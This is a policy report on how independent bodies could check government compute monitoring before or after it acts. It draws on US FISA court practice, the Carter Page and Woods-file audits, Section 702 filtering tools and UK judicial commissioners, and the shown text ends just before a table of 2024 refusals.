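# Prior authorization and after-the-fact review in compute monitoring

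## What compute monitoring is and when it can be checked

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Engineers count it in operations, the individual calculations a chip carries out. Compute monitoring means finding out who holds the chips that supply it and what the largest clusters of them are doing. Governments have begun to do this, mainly through export controls, and lawmakers are considering further schemes.

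Compute monitoring lets officials learn about private business and, in its strongest form, shut it down. An independent body can check the officials before they act, as a surveillance court does when it rules on a wiretap request, or review their actions afterwards. Intelligence services have worked under both arrangements for decades. Compute monitoring has almost no such record, so most conclusions about how to oversee it are inferred from surveillance law and other fields.

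### Why governments can track compute

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base the case for governing AI through compute on four properties of the hardware. First, large-scale training is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Second, a supplier can refuse someone a chip, whereas restricting access to a trained model is much harder. Third, computing power is easy to measure, so one party can report an amount and another can verify it. Fourth, a handful of firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a regulator has few companies to deal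 with.

Many developers rent their compute from cloud providers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out that these providers already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think a provider could probably tell from this information alone whether a job is training a model or running one, and how much compute it has used. To learn what data a model was trained on, or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, the provider would have to look at the customer's code and data. The term "cloud records" covers both kinds of information, although the second is much more sensitive.

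The practical argument for tracking is that some chips reach China despite export controls. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes Nvidia chips reaching China through grey markets. It also relays an allegation that the Chinese firm Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A US indictment in March 2026 accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues for location checks on the ground that the United States loses track of its chips once they are exported.

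Heim and colleagues give a different reason for compute monitoring, one that applies even without smuggling. Regulators often depend on what AI companies choose to report about themselves, and companies have growing incentives to obscure that information. Regulators could compare those reports with records held by compute providers.

Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring can expose personal information and commercial secrets, and can concentrate power in whoever runs it. It may also work less well than its supporters hope, because hardware and algorithms keep improving, some dangerous models need little compute, and controls give buyers a reason to evade them. The paper's suggested guardrails include exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls periodically, and attaching procedural safeguards to all of them. Its contributors disagree about which forms of monitoring would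 be desirable.

### Four stages of monitoring

A monitoring scheme can involve up to four kinds of government act, treated here as stages. A government may start by creating a chip registry, an official record of who owns or holds advanced AI chips and where the chips are. Sastry and colleagues list an international registry among their policy options. Officials then seek access to records. They may look up an owner in the registry or ask a cloud provider for a customer's identity and billing details, usage figures, logs or stored content.

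The next stage is changing telemetry rules. Telemetry is data that a chip or data centre reports automatically, such as its location, the size of its workload or signs of tampering. A telemetry rule sets what the equipment reports, how often, above what threshold and to whom. A small change to any of these can greatly increase what a government sees. The last stage is enforcement. An enforcement action is a measure against a particular party, ranging from a fine or the denial of a licence to an order to stop work or a remote shutdown.

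A registry or a telemetry rule applies to a whole class of owners, while a lookup or a shutdown usually targets a particular person or company. These acts also differ in how reversible they are. An agency can delete a record it should not have obtained, but it cannot erase what its staff learned from it. A company whose data centre was shut down for a month cannot recover the lost operating time.

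### What the law requires as of December 2026

In the United States, the rules in force are export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, has tightened its controls on advanced chips in steps since October 2022. Its latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the main requirement. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place on the US arms-embargo list. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of computing power, added up across linked data centres. Data centres that already served such customers have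 90 days to obtain a licence.

The same rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying shipments to US-headquartered users in those countries are exempt, but the exporter must report them. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting time on chips in third countries.

A licence of this kind is a check on companies, not on the government. The public may comment on the November rule, but the 60-day comment period began only when the rule took effect. The comments do not bind the agency, and the people who send them are not an independent review body.

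The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model, not the owner of the chips, to notify the European Commission when the compute used to train the model reaches a threshold. The threshold was 10<sup>25</sup> operations when the law was adopted in 2024.

Two earlier American schemes are no longer in force. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a tiered, worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controls on some trained models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule repealed most of it. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in 2023, was to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues treated the order as the beginning of a record-keeping system for compute. President Trump revoked it in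 January 2025.

Other measures are still proposals. The Chip Security Act would require ways of verifying where exported AI chips are. In mid-November, it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December, a senator was still pressing colleagues to pass chip export controls, IANS reported in *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Congress has not passed any of the pending bills on frontier AI either.

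### Before, during and after

Under prior authorization, the government must get an independent body's approval before it acts; otherwise the act is unlawful. Under ongoing supervision, an independent body checks an operation while it runs and sometimes has the power to stop it. In after-the-fact review, an independent body examines acts, programmes or laws already in operation.

These definitions adapt a distinction that the European Court of Human Rights draws in surveillance cases. Drawing on the court's judgments, Eskens, van Daalen and van Eijk (2016) explain in *10 Standards for Oversight and Transparency of National Intelligence Services* that oversight can happen when someone first orders the surveillance, while it is under way, or after it has ended. They count a minister's approval as prior oversight, but the definition above excludes it because a minister belongs to the government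 that wants to act. *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2023), from the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), instead uses "ex post" for everything after the authorization, including inspection of an operation that is still running.

The distinction between supervision and review is less clear for a programme with no natural end, such as a chip registry would be. A supervisor follows individual operations as they happen, while a reviewer assesses a period of the programme's past conduct, or the law behind it, as a whole.

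Eskens and colleagues want all three checks for intelligence services, and they consider prior approval by a judge essential for secret surveillance, where the risk of abuse is high. Most of the judgments they studied concerned surveillance of specific people, and the court had dealt with bulk programmes only twice by the time of their original report. In compute monitoring, their reasoning therefore fits access to one customer's records better than it fits the creation of a registry.

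The timing of a check is separate from its binding power, meaning power to forbid, stop or undo an act rather than only advise or report. A check can come early and still lack binding power. In France, a commission gives an opinion on surveillance requests in advance, and until a reform in 2021 the Prime Minister could disregard a negative one. The reform kept the timing of the check but made it able to stop surveillance. As FRA explains, if the Prime Minister wants to go ahead despite a negative opinion, the commission must now immediately take the case to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, which makes a final decision.

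Finland's later check is binding. Its intelligence ombudsman can order the services to suspend or end surveillance that the ombudsman considers unlawful. The ombudsman can also temporarily halt the use of a technique that a court has approved and refer the matter back to that court. By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights found in 2022 that the Bulgarian parliamentary committee overseeing surveillance could not order a remedy in any individual case. A company whose records a government had wrongly searched would probably do better under Finland's later check than under France's former early check.

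### The costs of checking early and late

Economists have analysed a similar choice for accidents. A government can require precautions in advance, through safety regulation, or let people act and make them pay for any damage, through liability. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two in a pair of papers. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) identifies four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

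The companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the argument into mathematics. A party spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability P(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + P(x)·h.

A party who faces only the threat of a lawsuit minimises something smaller,

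x + P(x)·u·min(h, y),

where u is the chance that anyone sues and y is the value of the party's assets. Take a firm that could do harm of 1,000, owns 400 and has an even chance of escaping suit (the figures are invented). It will take only as much care as if the harm were 200. Regulation avoids this weakness but has another. The regulator cannot see each party's h, so it sets one standard to suit the average, and that standard is too strict for safe parties and too lax for dangerous ones.

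Regulation does better than the threat of suit when u or y is low, or when the parties are much alike. Unless the threat of suit is very weak or fully effective, the best policy in the model uses both, and the required standard can then be lower than under regulation alone.

If a government agency takes the place of the risky party, the chance of suit is the factor that carries over most directly. Shavell notes that people may not sue over harm that is hard to trace to its source or spread thinly over many victims. Harm from secret access to records can have both features, since the owner of a chip cannot object to a lookup they were never told about. This favours prior authorization. Knowledge favours after-the-fact review, because an approver has to rule on what might happen, usually with only the agency's account to go on.

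Legal scholars have debated that weakness in the context of computer searches, where some US magistrate judges attach conditions to a warrant before the police examine a hard drive. Kerr (2010), in *Ex Ante Regulation of Computer Search and Seizure*, called such advance judgments "highly error-prone" because the judge hears only one side, and urged magistrates to leave the question to courts that review the search afterwards. He also argued that once a judge has set conditions, later litigation is about whether the police obeyed them, and courts never work out what a reasonable search is. Ohm (2011), in *Massive Hard Drives, General Warrants, and the Power of Magistrate Judges*, disagreed. Galle's *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* argues more broadly that timing would make no difference if information were perfect, actors were fully rational, and credit or insurance markets were complete,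 so a preference for early or late action has to rest on a particular failure of those assumptions.

A simple calculation, adapted from this line of thought and not found in Shavell's papers, makes the trade-off concrete for checks on government. Let p be the chance that an agency's request is wrongful and H the harm if a wrongful request goes ahead. An approver spots the fault with probability q, at a cost c for the review and d for the delay. Compared with no check at all, a prior check gains

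q·p·H − (c + d).

A later reviewer finds the fault with probability s, but can undo only a share r of the harm, at a cost k. The later check gains

s·r·p·H − k.

Both formulas assume that the body has binding power. The table applies them to two cases: looking up a chip's owner in a registry and forcing a data centre to shut down. All the numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

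| | Owner lookup | Forced shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the request is wrongful (p) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Harm if it is (H) | 100 | 100,000 |
| Chance that the approver spots the fault (q) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cost of prior review and delay (c + d) | 5 | 500 |
| Chance that a later reviewer finds the fault (s) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Share of harm that can be undone (r) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cost of later review (k) | 0.1 | 100 |
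| **Net gain from a prior check** | **−4.7** | **4,500** |
| **Net gain from a later check** | **0.3** | **1,700** |

For the lookup, the prior check prevents expected harm of 0.3 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.3 but takes review effort valued at 5, a net loss of 4.7. The later check recovers 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.4 and takes effort valued at 0.1. About one lookup in six would have to be wrongful for the prior check to prevent enough harm to offset its review effort. If one request covered 1,000 owners and took the same effort to review, H would rise to 100,000 and the prior check would have a net gain of 295, but the later check would still gain more, at about 400.

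For the shutdown, the prior check prevents 0.5 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 5,000 in harm and costs 500, for a net gain of 4,500. The later reviewer is much better at finding the fault, but most of the damage is permanent by then, so the later check recovers only 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 1,800 and costs 100, for a net gain of 1,700. The result depends heavily on r, the share of the harm that a reviewer can undo. The later check would have the larger net gain if r were a little over half, say because the government paid prompt compensation, or if prior review and delay cost more than 3,300, which is conceivable in an emergency. If the prior check were only advisory and the agency followed the advice half of the time, its net gain would fall to 2,000.

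The formulas omit deterrence, which is central to Shavell's model. Officials who expect scrutiny may send fewer bad requests. If the prospect of prior review halves the share of wrongful shutdown requests, from 0.1 to 0.05, the approver catches fewer faults and the formula shows a gain of only 2,000. The true gain over having no check is 7,000, because the prospect of review also prevented half of the harm. A low refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret. FRA reports that the French commission attributes its small number of negative opinions to the services' good understanding of the law. But an approver who missed most faults would also issue few negative opinions.

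Secrecy can lower s, because a reviewer who relies on complaints will find little if the victims do not know what happened to them. If secrecy cut s from 0.8 to 0.1 in the lookup example, the later check would result in a small loss of 0.05. For the shutdown, the same s of 0.1 would leave a gain of only 100, although a shutdown is hard to hide from its victim. A reviewer who can inspect the agency's files without waiting for a complaint can keep s high, so the right to inspect may matter more to a late check than its timing.

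The approver can also err by refusing a proper request. The formulas have no separate term for this error, but a refusal can be treated as a very long delay.

A government can also use both checks. If the approver in the shutdown example stops half of the wrongful requests and a reviewer later examines the rest, the review adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 100,000 − 100 = 800, and the two checks together gain 5,300. This total assumes that the approver and reviewer make unrelated mistakes. A reviewer who works from the same agency file that misled the approver will add less. For a single lookup, adding prior approval to the later check would still lose money.

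## The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court: judges who approve surveillance in advance

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The US government usually needs an order from one of the court's judges before it wiretaps a suspected spy or searches that person's home for intelligence purposes. The court's record offers some evidence of how often an approver who hears only the agency's account will spot a bad request, a rate for which the calculations above used invented figures.

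The Chief Justice of the United States picks the court's eleven judges from the federal district courts, which are trial courts. The judges must come from at least seven judicial circuits, and three must live within 20 miles of Washington. They typically sit for a week at a time in rotation, according to the court's website, as quoted in American Press' *FISA court based in Washington, has 11 judges*. A judge serves for at most seven years, and the statute, as reproduced on OpenJurist, bars a second term. The agencies therefore have no say in who hears their requests, and no judge can seek reappointment. But the Chief Justice alone chooses the judges, and nobody has to confirm the choices. A separate three-judge court of review hears appeals, and its decisions can be appealed to the Supreme Court.

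### How a request reaches a judge

An application for an individual order starts inside an agency, most often the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and needs the Attorney General's approval before it goes to the court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the applicant must identify or describe the target, swear to the facts that justify the request, and state what information the agency wants to collect and for how long. The application must also include "minimization" procedures, which limit what the agency may collect, keep and share about Americans.

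The government sends the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. The court's staff lawyers review it, and the court may raise questions or warn that it will not approve the request as drafted. The government can then revise the request, withdraw it or go ahead with a final application.

One judge decides each request without hearing from the target, who does not know about it. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, the phone line, account or place that the agency wants to watch. A judge who refuses must give written reasons, and the government may appeal but cannot take the same request to another judge of the court. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance before applying to the court, but must apply within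 seven days.

The court can appoint an outside expert, called an amicus curiae, to argue for privacy or explain a technology. An amicus is most useful when a case raises a new legal question. In a routine case about one suspect, the court lacks someone who knows the facts and could correct any errors the agency has made.

### A year of collection without named targets

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, requires a judge's approval at a different point. It covers foreigners outside the United States whose messages pass through American companies, and the court never rules on individual targets. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes the procedure in detail.

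Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sign one or more certifications stating the categories of intelligence the agencies want to collect. The court has approved four: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. Three sets of rules accompany each certification. Targeting procedures determine whom the agencies may select, minimization procedures govern what they may keep and share, and querying procedures govern how staff may search the stored messages. A judge checks whether the certification and its rules comply with the statute and with the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The judge also considers how well the agencies followed their earlier rules. Approval lasts up to a year.

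From then on, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI choose the targets themselves. Before an analyst starts collection on an email address or phone number, the agency must record why it believes the user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have relevant information. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's choices later. A provider ordered to hand over messages can challenge the order before the court, which can also punish a refusal as contempt.

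In 2025, the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702, a fifth more than in 2024. Individual probable-cause orders covered 606 targets that year, including 49 "US persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents). Eleven judges who also have ordinary caseloads could not examine 350,000 people individually, so at this scale they have to approve rules in advance instead of individual targets. This suggests that the yearly certification is a closer model for a chip registry or a telemetry rule than the individual order is.

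Once the court has approved the rules for collection, agency staff can search the results without asking a judge. Those results include Americans' messages with foreign targets. The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans' messages in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but far below the 119,383 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

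Judges disagree about whether these searches need a separate warrant. The surveillance court held in 2024 that they do not. In February 2025, a federal district court in New York held that they generally do, in the case of a permanent resident whom agents had arrested in 2011 on his way to Pakistan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), the court reasoned that lawfully collecting a message does not by itself entitle the government to search the collection for a particular American. The searches in that case had taken place over many months, and the judge found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have frustrated the investigation.

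Yet the district court allowed the evidence. The judge concluded that the agents had acted in good faith because they had followed minimization procedures that the surveillance court had approved. The early approval weakened the later remedy, much as Kerr feared conditions on computer warrants would. As of March 2026, the case was on its second appeal.

### What the approval figures show

Two official counts of individual applications give very different impressions. The Justice Department (2026) told Congress that it filed 254 final applications in 2025 for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both, and that 250 of these included electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all 250 and changed the government's proposed order in only eight.

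Since 2015, the law has also required the judiciary to provide a count, which appears in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The count starts from proposed applications, so it captures changes and withdrawals made before the final filing.

| Outcome of proposed applications in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
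| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |
| **Total** | **257** | **100%** |

In the second count, the court turned down or changed 100 of the 257 proposals, or 39%. Some of those denials are requests that the government withdrew, wholly or partly, after learning that the court would not grant them as submitted. This supports the government's claim that weak applications meet resistance before they become final. It also weakens the long-standing criticism that the court is a rubber stamp, which the first count seems to support. If judges simply signed whatever arrived, the two counts would look much the same.

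It is harder to tell how much the court resisted, because the published totals count both a new reporting duty and a sharp cut in what the agency may collect as modifications. The totals also don't show whether the facts in the approved applications were true. If three of the 257 requests had no proper basis and the court caught them all, it would deny three. If 30 had no proper basis and the court caught one in ten, it would still deny three, but it would also approve 27 that it should have stopped. To tell these two cases apart, someone has to compare the approved applications with the agency's files.

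The number of approvals is also a poor guide to how much the government sees. Orders for business records somewhat resemble the access to customer files that compute monitoring would involve. The government made three final applications for these orders in 2025, two of which did not single out a person, an account or a personal device. Yet ODNI counted 268,369 unique identifiers, such as phone numbers or email addresses, in the information collected under such orders that year. The FBI can obtain some kinds of records without a judge's approval by issuing a national security letter. The Justice Department's figures for 2025 add up to 29,203 such requests.

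### The Carter Page applications

The best-known check of approved applications against agency files concerns Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FBI obtained an order to monitor Page and three renewals, each from a different judge. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to the FBI's files and staff, published a review that found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications, seven of them in the first.

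The FBI's applications left out several facts that would have helped Page. They cited Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers but omitted that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency for years and had told that agency about some of those dealings. The FBI also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's political opponents had paid for. In January 2017, Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that cast doubt on the reports, but the FBI did not tell the court this when it later sought renewals. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email so that it described Page as "not a source" for the other agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

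The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to seek the orders, but was not satisfied with officials' explanations for the errors. In January 2020, the court disclosed that the Justice Department now believed at least the last two orders had lacked probable cause.

None of the four judges had been obviously careless. The applications were long and detailed, and nothing in them indicated what was missing. A lawyer for the target might have known about the contacts with the other agency, but targets of secret surveillance have no lawyer representing them when the court considers an application.

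One politically charged case might be unusual, so the inspector general's auditors then examined a wider set of 29 applications concerning US persons, which eight FBI field offices had prepared between October 2014 and September 2019. An internal rule from 2001 requires the FBI to keep a file for each application with a document to support every factual statement. The auditors compared the applications with these files, which are called Woods files after the official who devised the rule.

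The auditors reported their first results in March 2020. For four of the 29 applications, the FBI could not find the file. In each of the other 25, the auditors found apparent errors or statements without adequate support, about 20 per application on average. Within days, the court ordered the government to re-examine all 29 cases and report whether the errors mattered. James Boasberg had become presiding judge that January, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Current and Past Members* (2026). By the time of the order, he had already barred FBI staff from working on new surveillance applications if they were under disciplinary or criminal review over earlier ones.

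By the time of the final audit, in September 2021, the government had told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications. The Justice Department classed only four of them as material, meaning important enough to bear on a judge's decision. For many of the other doubtful statements, officials had found the supporting document elsewhere. The auditors also learned that the support file was missing or incomplete for at least 179 of the more than 7,000 applications the court had authorized between January 2015 and March 2020.

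The audit shows that errors of fact were routine and that the judges could not see them. The FBI keeps the Woods files, so a judge reading an application cannot tell when a supporting document does not exist. The audit does not suggest that most of the court's orders were baseless. Its sample was small and not random, and the department that had made the applications also judged which errors were material.

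Congress changed the rules in April 2024. Applicants must now certify that each application is accurate and complete, and include any information they know of that might clear the target. If they use material from political sources or the press, they must disclose where it came from and corroborate it. A request to extend surveillance of a US person must generally go to the same judge, who is more likely to notice if it contradicts the earlier application. These rules make omissions riskier for the agency, but they still depend on its honesty and diligence because the judge does not see the file.

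### The filtering tools

The same law of April 2024 required FBI staff to write down their reason and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before each search of Section 702 data for Americans' messages. It also required the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days.

In August 2024, Justice Department officials learned of an FBI tool, the "Advanced Filter Function", that bypassed these rules. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*, a user could pick a case file or an account from a menu and bring up the messages of people who had been in touch with a foreign target. This looked like sorting the results of an earlier search, but the Justice Department concluded that each selection was a new search of the raw data. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. The court described the episode in its opinion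 of March 18, 2025, which also approved another year of collection and became public in September 2025.

In the next yearly ruling, on March 17, 2026, the judge again renewed the programme but objected to filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies were using. The *New York Times* reported that the agencies must rebuild the tools, according to Nextgov/FCW, which had not confirmed the report itself. According to that report, the court reasoned that narrowing the results to one American's messages turns a search about a foreigner into a search about that American, which is subject to stricter limits. Government talking points described the problem more mildly, saying that the approach "could present deficiencies" and that the administration had until April 16 to correct it or appeal.

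The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, argues that the lawbreaking was systematic and spread from one agency to three, and that the Justice Department, which had exposed the first tool, appears to have accepted its successor. It also argues that the low official figure for 2024 is incomplete because the FBI did not count searches made with the first tool, and that the 2025 figures are incomplete too if the press accounts are right.

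Nobody outside the government can determine how serious the violations were, because the 2026 opinion is still secret. The 2024 law gave officials 180 days to review significant opinions for release, and the deadline for this one passed on September 13, 2026. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff called the delay illegal and demanded the names of the officials responsible, according to *Senators* (2026) on the website VPNLab.io. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued for the document on November 24. According to the complaint, as summarised in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026), the intelligence director's office agreed in October to handle the group's request quickly and then stopped answering.

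The yearly renewal let the court examine the tools regularly and gave it some leverage over the agencies that ran them, but that leverage worked slowly. The court was objecting to tools of the same kind 19 months after the Justice Department found the first one, and both times it let collection continue. Refusing would have threatened a programme that, by the government's account, contributes to more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing. Because a judge may hesitate to stop a whole programme over one defective part, it matters that the court can attach conditions and that someone can verify that the agencies meet them.

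### Collection after the law lapsed

Congress had to renew Section 702 every few years, and in 2026 it could not agree on whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans. It passed several short extensions while talks continued. A three-year compromise seemed possible until early June, when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking Trump's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats then refused to renew the law, as Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports. Section 702 expired on June 12.

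Collection continued because Congress had written a transition rule into the law. Any order or directive issued under Section 702 "shall continue in effect" until its expiry date. The court's approval of March 17, 2026 runs for a year, so the agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027. Until then, the court keeps its authority over the programme, and providers must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits. In 2008, the court relied on a similar rule to enforce directives under an earlier surveillance law that had already expired.

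As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not restored the section, though the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had asked it to in November. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the newly elected Congress takes over, and that Wyden and others opposed this because they want a warrant requirement first. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of November 18 it was unclear whether the bill would include it.

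If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual order for each target once the approval runs out. There are more than 1,300 existing targets for every application the court received in 2025. Many of those targets could not qualify for an individual order, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or works for one. Section 702 requires only that the target be a foreigner who is likely to have useful intelligence.

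A year-long approval can therefore keep a programme running for months after its legal basis has expired. This spares the agencies a sudden halt, but it also prevents Congress from ending collection promptly by letting the law lapse. By inference, anyone drafting a yearly approval for a compute programme would have to decide whether it should also outlast the law.

### What the court can refuse and what others must tell it

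The government has published two of the court's refusals from early 2025. On January 28, a judge turned down an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the government had not established probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the facilities it wanted to monitor. Three weeks later, the court refused the first certification for drug trafficking. It found the plan generally lawful but wanted the NSA and the CIA to add to their rules the stricter test that FISA applies to information about US persons. The agencies amended the rules, and the court approved them on April 9.

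Both refusals concerned questions that a judge can assess from the papers, namely whether the stated facts met the legal test and whether the rules matched the statute. A judge who hears only one side may still get questions of law wrong. The court had for years renewed a bulk phone-records programme that a federal oversight board later found unlawful.

The court also supervises surveillance after approving it. It requires the government to report every known compliance problem, and it can call hearings, order the agencies to delete data, or limit or end their authority. But it has no inspectors of its own. Justice Department lawyers discovered the first filtering tool, and the inspector general's staff opened the Woods files.

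Those auditors also need records. When the Justice Department tried to check whether searches made with the first filtering tool had followed the rules, it found that the government had not kept enough information to tell. The Brennan Center thinks the true number of searches about Americans in 2024 is probably unknowable.

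## UK judicial commissioners: a judge's approval on top of a minister's

In the United Kingdom, the office that approves surveillance warrants also has its own inspectors, who can examine an agency's files afterwards. The US surveillance court has no inspectors of its own.

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* places a "double lock" on the most intrusive powers. A minister decides to issue a warrant, and a judicial commissioner must then approve the decision. The Prime Minister appoints the commissioners, who are serving or retired senior judges, for renewable three-year terms. One of them, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, leads the others and heads the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). Sir Brian Leveson has held that post since 2019. Because the commissioners can be reappointed, they have somewhat less protection from the government than the US judges, who cannot serve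 a second term. The Home Secretary, whose warrants they review, also sets IPCO's budget.

### From application to appeal

Suppose MI5, the domestic security service, wants to listen to a suspect's phone calls. Its officials write an application that identifies the suspect, describes what they want to do and explains why. Civil servants at the Home Office check it and pass it to the Home Secretary, who must decide personally.

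The Home Secretary must decide whether the warrant is necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for the country's economic well-being where that bears on national security. The Home Secretary must also decide whether the intrusion is proportionate to what MI5 hopes to achieve, and be satisfied that MI5 has proper arrangements for handling the material.

The papers then go to a commissioner, who reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality and can ask for more information before ruling. An approved warrant lasts six months, and a renewal goes through both stages again. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide whether to approve the warrant, unless it was the Investigatory Powers Commissioner who refused.

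Only the commissioner's decision, not the minister's, counts as prior authorization. When the police want to hack a suspect's device, which the Act calls "equipment interference", a chief constable or another head of a law enforcement body, rather than a minister, issues the warrant and a commissioner reviews it. Commissioners also approve categories of less private datasets, as well as technical capability notices, which oblige a company to maintain the means of carrying out warrants. Apple is contesting one of these notices, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026).

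In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant before a commissioner approves it. A commissioner must rule by the end of the third working day after the day of issue, so a warrant issued on a Friday can run until the following Wednesday. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses and the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The commissioner may also order it to destroy what it collected, but whatever it did before the refusal remains lawful. The minister cannot appeal against the refusal itself.

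This exception is fairly common. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), 264 of the year's 3,058 warrants for targeted interception were urgent, as were 565 of the 3,028 for targeted hacking. Across both types, the independent check came after the warrant had taken effect in about one case in seven. The check was still quick and binding, which made it much stronger than most after-the-fact review.

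### Is it a second decision or a review of the first?

The Act requires commissioners to apply "the same principles as would be applied by a court" in judicial review, the procedure in which English courts examine whether a public body acted lawfully. Traditionally, the judge asks whether the official had the legal power, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that a reasonable official could have reached, rather than whether the decision was the best one.

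Critics of the bill, including the campaign group Liberty, argued in 2015 and 2016 that this would leave the real decision with ministers. Under the traditional test, if a minister approved six months of listening to a suspect's brother and the commissioner found the case for it weak but arguable, the commissioner would have to approve it too. A US judge in the same position must personally find probable cause, without deferring to the Attorney General.

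While Parliament was considering the bill, supporters including Lord Pannick, a leading public-law barrister, replied that judicial review becomes stricter when a decision interferes with fundamental rights. Since the Human Rights Act of 1998, a court in such a case has had to consider for itself whether the interference is proportionate. It asks whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure serves that aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the person affected. The commissioner in the example could refuse if the brother's phone records would have answered MI5's question.

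Parliament moved the text towards the stricter reading by requiring the commissioners to consider necessity and proportionality carefully enough to meet the Act's general privacy obligations, which include considering less intrusive means. In March 2018, shortly before approvals began, IPCO (2018) stated in a notice that the commissioners would not simply ask whether the minister's decision was reasonable in the traditional sense, because that would not provide an independent safeguard.

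On paper, this settles much of the dispute in the supporters' favour, but it leaves open how much weight a commissioner gives to a minister's judgement about a threat. English courts usually give ministers considerable latitude on national security, and a commissioner who does the same will seldom find that a warrant's benefits are too small to justify it. Because the decisions are secret, outsiders cannot compare the commissioners' reasoning with their stated approach.

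### Thirteen refusals

IPCO's figures for 2024 give some indication of how the commissioners use their power. The table groups the applications they had to rule on.

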